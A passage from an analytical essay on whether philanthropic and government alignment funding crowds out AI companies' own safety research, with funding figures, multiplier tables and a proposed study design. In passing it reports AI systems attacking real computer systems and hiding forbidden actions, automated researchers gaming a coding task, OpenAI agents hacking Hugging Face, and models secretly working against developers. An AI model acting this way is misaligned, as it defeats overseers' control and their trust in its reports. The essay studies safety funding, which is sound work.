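The same pressures affect companies' choice of research. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehavior. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real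 computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find the causes and explain them to the public.

The team still does basic research on how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations, but fully explaining how a model works is no longer its main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams moved toward problems that matter to a company with models already in use, which may leave more of the long-term work to outside funders.

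Regulation and reputation also lead companies to fund alignment research, though it is harder to tell how much. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies that help write the standards will need research on how to test models against them. They may also hope that setting standards themselves will make stricter laws less likely.

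Some companies also have a stated public mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). This legal form gives its managers more freedom to pay for research with no clear commercial return, but doesn't require them to spend a minimum amount on it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, perhaps to make it look like a normal company to investors.

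### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pools money from governments, charities and companies. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first funders included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million.

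Some of the support is not cash. Amazon and Anthropic contributed computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and DIGIT reports that the cloud computing credits could be worth up to £5 million. Private investors can also fund startups that work on alignment.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed the full proposals. It then funded 60 projects, mostly with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The projects include LawZero's system, the Stanford work on training, and a study by economists at Yale and MIT of how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

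In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round of the fund in summer 2026, but the project's website now says a similar program is unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

In explaining its contribution, OpenAI said companies are best placed to do research that requires their most advanced models, a lot of computing power, or close contact with the people building and deploying the models. It wants independent researchers to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, including ideas that would still be useful if today's main methods stop working.

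This division is reasonable, and the fund's projects in mathematics and economics fit it fairly well. But it is OpenAI's description of its own strengths, and the boundary is not strict in practice. For example, Goodfire's detectors are practical tools for catching misbehavior, much like the ones Anthropic now wants.

### What OpenAI's $7.5 million says about its total spending

OpenAI's contribution to the £27 million counts as private research because the company is paying, even though other people do the work, so not all of the £27 million is outside funding. Nor is the contribution evidence that public money attracted private money, because it does not show that OpenAI's total spending on alignment went up.

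Suppose a company would have spent $100 million on alignment research if the fund did not exist, including $10 million in grants to outside researchers. The table shows, in millions of dollars, three ways it could find $7.5 million for the fund.

| | No fund | New money | Taken from other grants | Taken from internal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | 90 | 90 | 90 | 82.5 |
| Other outside grants | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
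| Contribution to the fund | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total private research | 100 | 107.5 | 100 | 100 |

The press release would be the same in all three cases, but private research rises only if the money is new. Comparing the company's budget with the previous year's would not show whether it is new either, because alignment budgets may be growing anyway. If the company had already decided to spend another $7.5 million on independent research, the fund would have changed only where the money went.

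OpenAI says its grant increases the number of already-vetted projects that the fund can support. At the average of about £450,000 per project, £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12. Those researchers could benefit even if OpenAI took the money from its other alignment work, but the extra projects would then have replaced research elsewhere.

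## Whether the findings apply to alignment funding

None of the earlier cases closely matches alignment research. As in biomedicine, most outside money goes to universities and nonprofits. But the AI companies are few and rich, and they compete with outside funders for a small number of experienced researchers. Under these conditions, outside funding is unlikely to fully displace company research, but there is also little reason to expect it to stimulate company research as strongly as economists found in aerospace.

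| Condition in alignment research | Closest earlier case | Likely effect on the multiplier (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Most money goes to universities and nonprofits | National Institutes of Health grants | Makes full crowding out less likely |
| The main companies are not short of money | Large firms in the Czech program | Removes a common cause of crowding in |
| Experienced researchers are scarce | Engineers during military buildups | Companies lose researchers, but their spending may rise or fall |
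| Both sides can buy computing power | Sequencing machines in the genome race | Small |
| Outside researchers publish their results | Merck's free gene data | Lowers m if a company only needs the result to exist |
| New rivals need enormous sums to enter | Leading firms in the study of university science | Small |
| A handful of companies matter | Celera | Hard to predict |
| Outside funding is large for the field but small beside the companies' total budgets | Cystic fibrosis | Small for one grant, larger for a big expansion |

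### Who gets the money and who needs it

An AI company can't use a university's grant to pay its own staff. It could still drop a project that an outside group has taken on, but it would have to know about the outside project, trust the people doing it, and be willing to wait. Waiting is a problem for a company that wants results within 6 to 18 months, as Anthropic's interpretability team now does.

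The large AI companies can afford any alignment project they consider worthwhile, provided they can find people to do it. Outside funding will therefore affect their spending mainly by changing which projects they consider worthwhile or who is available to work on them. A young alignment company such as Goodfire is more like the energy startups that won small-business awards. A grant could pay for a first test that persuades investors to put in more money.

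### Researchers and computing power

Outside funders are now trying to hire from the same small group of people as AI companies. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The foundation encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries and has started a program to find founders for new safety organizations. It thinks many people, especially those at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects.

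The foundation's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, its launch announcement, acknowledges that the nonprofit may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other organizations. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and another nonprofit, Timaeus, so the first research it displaced was probably also done outside companies. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution pays well above the usual rate at nonprofits and universities, but less than the leading companies do once the shares they give employees are included.

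Higher pay could raise company spending even as companies do less research, as with engineers during military buildups. A funder can reduce this problem by recruiting people who would not otherwise work on alignment, since this doesn't take researchers away from companies. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

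Computing power is different because outside funders buy too little of it to affect the price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-funded developers together probably used less than half, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. Some companies also give computing power away. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered outside safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service.

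Outsiders may have more trouble getting access to the most advanced models. According to Resolution, companies are likely to keep some of these models private for long periods, or share them only with organizations that have invested heavily in security. Where research depends on such models, outside groups cannot easily replace company research, so funding them should displace less of it.

### Open results and new rivals

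Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly unless the results could be misused. Any company can use published results for free, which could lead companies to do less research of their own. Like Merck with gene sequences, an AI company needs reliable training methods but doesn't need to own them. Unlike a drug company, though, it can't count on patents, because its rivals can use the same public methods.

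A published method may still lead a company to do more research, since the company needs its own researchers to adapt the method to its models.

University inventions seem to have reduced research at established companies partly by helping startups compete with them. Trained people may matter as much as inventions. Arora and colleagues cite a study by Tartari and Stern that found more local startups when universities received more funding, but not when national laboratories did. They suggest this is because universities also train people. Alignment grants also pay for training, and some of the people trained will start companies. But a startup would need billions of dollars of computing power to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, which alignment research doesn't provide.

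In the study by Arora and colleagues, leading firms hardly reduced their patenting when universities patented more. In AI, companies' share of the papers at a major machine learning conference rose from 10 percent in 2004 to 30 percent in 2016, as public research also grew. This suggests that public research has not driven companies out, though it doesn't show that it caused them to do more research, because the same opportunities attracted both companies and public researchers.

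### A few very large companies

When Celera stopped sequencing human DNA, it ended one of the largest private efforts in the field. A few managers can likewise change private research on a whole alignment agenda, as Anthropic's interpretability team may have done when it changed its priorities in December 2026. An average across thousands of firms is a poor guide to how those managers will respond to a grant. But a funder can ask a handful of companies what they plan to do, which would be impractical in most industries.

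Outside funding has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. These sums are small compared with the companies' total budgets, much as the cystic fibrosis charity's spending was small compared with Vertex's revenue, but they are large relative to what anyone spends on alignment.

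Crude estimates of company pay for technical safety work range from $45 million to $450 million a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest outside funder, made $140 million of technical grants in 2025, so by these estimates companies spent 0.3 to 3.2 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.1, the multiplier m would be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, so even a reliable elasticity would not give a reliable multiplier. Unlike a startup with no research budget, these companies spend enough that they could cut their own spending by the full amount of a single grant, since a $10 million grant equals 2 to 22 percent of their estimated spending.

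### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI systems can do alignment research, progress depends less on the supply of human researchers and more on computing power. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the number of human researchers as a limit on alignment progress. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 on this task means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

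Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI systems reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found.

The results did not transfer as well to other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, produced no clear improvement. The AI systems also tried to cheat. On one coding task, an AI that was supposed to find a way to predict whether code was correct ran the code and read off the answer instead.

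*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study, tested whether AI systems could mitigate ten known alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. It suggests that the systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released version on alignment. The scores cover only the ten failures, so they do not show that the model was equally well aligned in other ways.

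Other evidence suggests that computing is becoming a larger share of research costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. $52 million of Resolution's $160 million grant depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

The need for people to choose problems and check results still limits research, though. Wen and colleagues say the main difficulty is increasingly designing tests that AI systems can't game. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Computing power alone sets the pace only in Anthropic's scenario of full automation.

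Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan must produce a reliable estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly working against its developers, and it fails if the first system already is. Funding more computing cannot by itself provide that assurance.

So far, the shortage has moved only partly to computing power, and mainly for problems with a clear measure of success. For those problems, companies can replace a departing researcher more easily, so outside hiring should displace less of their work. But outside funders now risk paying for work a company could do very cheaply. Suppose a $1 million grant pays a university group to solve a problem that a company's AI systems would have solved for $18,000. The company saves $18,000, so m is −0.018, which looks like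 almost no crowding out. But the grant has achieved little, because the company would have solved the problem anyway.

### A $10 million grant

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on either a "covered" agenda, which companies also fund, or one that companies don't fund. The table shows what happens to the covered agenda under four values of m.

| m | Where the value comes from | Change in company spending | Total added to the agenda |
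|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Wallsten's study of small-business awards | −$10 million | $0 |
| −0.5 | An assumed case of partial crowding out | −$5 million | $5 million |
| 0.075 | The average for grants to companies | +$0.75 million | $10.75 million |
| 0.64 | American aerospace | +$6.4 million | $16.4 million |

The lowest and highest values are the least likely for alignment, because Wallsten studied companies that received the money themselves, and the aerospace figure may include research that companies did because they expected weapons orders. For a typical alignment grant, a value between about −0.5 and slightly above 0 seems plausible, but this is a judgment based on the earlier cases, since nobody has estimated m for alignment.

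More research is useful only if the research is worth doing. The grant to the covered agenda does more good when:

(1 + m) × value per dollar of the covered agenda > value per dollar of the ignored agenda

If m is −0.5, the covered agenda has to be more than twice as valuable per dollar as the ignored one to be the better choice. If m is 0.075, it can be up to 7 percent less valuable and still be the better choice, and if m is 0.64, up to 39 percent less. If m is −1, the ignored agenda is the better choice as long as it has any value.

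The rule assumes that companies do not respond to the grant for the ignored agenda. They have no spending there to cut, but a promising result might persuade them to start funding it, which would make that grant more valuable. The rule also treats company and outside dollars as equally useful. If companies keep half their results secret, losing some of their research matters less. For example, if m is −0.5 and a company dollar is worth half as much as an outside dollar, a $10 million grant adds the equivalent of $7.5 million in published research instead of $5 million.

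Foundations may also lack staff more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check suitable projects. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its work. A foundation in this position should compare grants by how much good they do per hour of staff time, which could favor one large grant to a covered agenda over several small ones to obscure agendas.

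### Where displaced company money goes

A company that spends less on one alignment agenda may spend the money on another. It may also spend it on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The rule above counts the displaced money as worth nothing, so it needs another term when m is negative:

(1 + m) × value of the covered agenda − m × value of the displaced money's new use > value of the ignored agenda

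All three values are per dollar, and a dollar of research on the covered agenda is worth 1. The table uses a $10 million grant with an m of −0.5, which displaces $5 million.

| New use of the displaced $5 million | Value per dollar | Total value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Equally useful alignment research | 1 | $10 million |
| Alignment research that is half as useful | 0.5 | $7.5 million |
| Something with no effect on AI risk | 0 | $5 million |
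| Capabilities research that does some harm | −0.5 | $2.5 million |
| Capabilities research that does serious harm | −1 | $0 |

In the first row, crowding out does no damage because the companies have moved to another useful agenda and their total spending on alignment has not changed. In the last row, the harm from capabilities research cancels the whole benefit of the grant.

Nobody has published evidence on which is more common. Wen and colleagues report that they have far more promising alignment ideas than researchers to pursue them, so a researcher whose project becomes unnecessary should have other alignment work to do. Computing power is easier to move to capabilities research, because the same chips can train a more powerful model. Popp and Newell's study of energy patents suggested that firms move research toward whatever promises the most profit. If AI companies do the same, displacement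 will become more harmful as computing takes up more of their alignment budgets.

### The case for funding agendas that companies also fund

Outside researchers can study the same subject as a company and still produce work the company would not. Resolution argues that safety research at AI companies has settled on too few approaches, most of them based purely on experiments. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have reasons to play down risks and prefer solutions that help them financially. It also says companies have adopted some methods that outsiders developed first.

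Independence can be valuable in itself. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped investigate. OpenAI's staff might have reached the same conclusions, but the public would have had less reason to trust them. Redwood could help partly because outside funders had paid it for years to study how AI systems misbehave, a subject companies also study.

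Outside funding also pays to train people, and trained people seem to encourage research at established companies more than published articles do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities are well suited to interpretability research because much of it can be done without the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Students who learn to do this research on a grant may later join companies.

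But these reasons justify funding particular projects, not everything in a covered agenda. A foundation could, for instance, pay for long-term interpretability research and leave companies to build tools for their current products. Independence is also limited when the funders' wealth comes from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Organizations that depend on that money may find it harder to criticize the companies behind it.

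### The case for avoiding them

Companies have the money and a commercial reason to solve problems that make their products unreliable. A foundation that funds the same work takes up the time of researchers who could be doing something no company will pay for. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research probably would not happen without outside support, so funding it adds more to the total amount of research than funding experimental work does.

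The loss from drawing researchers away from other work can be large even if companies do not cut their spending. In a comment on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun 2026), a user named Buck writes that research on the inner mechanisms of AI models has probably been bad for AI safety overall because its researchers could have done more useful things. If that is right, the agenda's value per dollar is too low for even a positive m to make it worth funding.

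The main difficulty with this argument is that companies may ignore an agenda because it is unpromising. They know a lot about which methods work on advanced models, and a funder who avoids their choices could end up with the weakest ideas. But commercial companies will also ignore some very useful research, such as a study showing that their product is dangerous, so their lack of interest is only weak evidence against an agenda.

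It is also hard to say which research agendas companies already cover. Interpretability is among the subjects companies fund most visibly, yet independent funders have described interpretability on small models as neglected by companies. A foundation would do better to compare individual projects, rather than whole agendas, with what companies plan to do in the next year or two. A project that seems to duplicate company work today may become neglected when the company changes its priorities.

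### Why more company research may not reduce risk

Even if outside funding leads companies to do more alignment research, people may not be safer. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions also makes it more useful, so companies are likely to sell it for more purposes. Suppose a new training method cuts the chance of a serious accident in each use from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the company then sells the system for three times as many uses, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

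*When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that the effect of safety research depends on how AI systems fail. More research should help if systems fail gradually, because people can notice small problems and fix them. But if a system seems safe until it suddenly fails badly, research that makes it look safe enough to release could make things worse.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)* concludes that funders should spend more on policy and advocacy, preferably without cutting research, but taking money from it if necessary. Rules that slow unsafe releases would make it harder for companies to turn every safety improvement into wider use. The argument is about where the next dollar should go, and it depends on policy work succeeding, which is also uncertain.

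Alignment research can also lead a company to stop a release, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. Research on detecting misbehavior therefore seems less likely to increase risk than research that only makes a model behave well in ordinary use. But the same tests could help OpenAI fix the model's faults and release a more powerful model sooner, so the effect depends on what the company does with the results.

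### How to test for crowding out in alignment

A sudden change in outside funding could show how companies respond. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022. It had set aside $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. The fund's staff resigned on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some researchers never received the money promised to them, while others tried to return what they had, according to a Reuters report summarized by ABI.

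The collapse had nothing to do with which alignment agendas were promising, so an economist could work out how much funding each agenda lost, then compare company papers and hiring before and after. Suppose one agenda lost $8 million and another lost $1 million. If company papers rose from 20 to 35 a year in the first and from 20 to 28 in the second, the first agenda's extra seven papers would suggest that companies had replaced some of the lost research, and that the grants had been crowding out company research. If company papers rose less in the first agenda than in the second, that would suggest crowding in.

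No published study appears to have tried this, although much of the data exists. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers company and academic papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides safety and reliability research into eight categories. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses authors' employers and the funders they acknowledge, which would help separate research that companies fund from research they perform. For outside activity, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects of four training programs by subject.

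The test would still have serious problems:

- FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, so the collapse affected a company as well as the charity's grantees. The study should check whether its results change without Anthropic.
- OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Companies then had new reasons to work on some agendas more than others.
- Safety researchers often publish online without writing a formal paper, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, and companies may not publish their results at all. The study would need to count blog posts and job advertisements too.
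- Other funders may have replaced some of the lost money, and $30 million may have been too little to change what companies did.

The rapid growth of funding in 2026 gives economists more money to study but makes it harder to isolate the effect of grants on company research. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more partly because AI is advancing quickly, which also gives companies a reason to spend more. Much of the expected new funding also depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value. Company research and outside grants would probably both fall, and an economist could mistake the shared decline for evidence of crowding in.

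The Alignment Project may offer a cleaner test, because OpenAI says its contribution to the fund did not influence which projects the program chose. Some agendas must have gained more than others from the extra money, depending on which projects happened to be near the cutoff. Economists could compare what companies later did in each agenda, much as they have done with windfalls from the National Institutes of Health. With only 60 grants in the first round, the estimate would be very imprecise. It would be more useful if several funders ranked their applications and shared the rankings with researchers.
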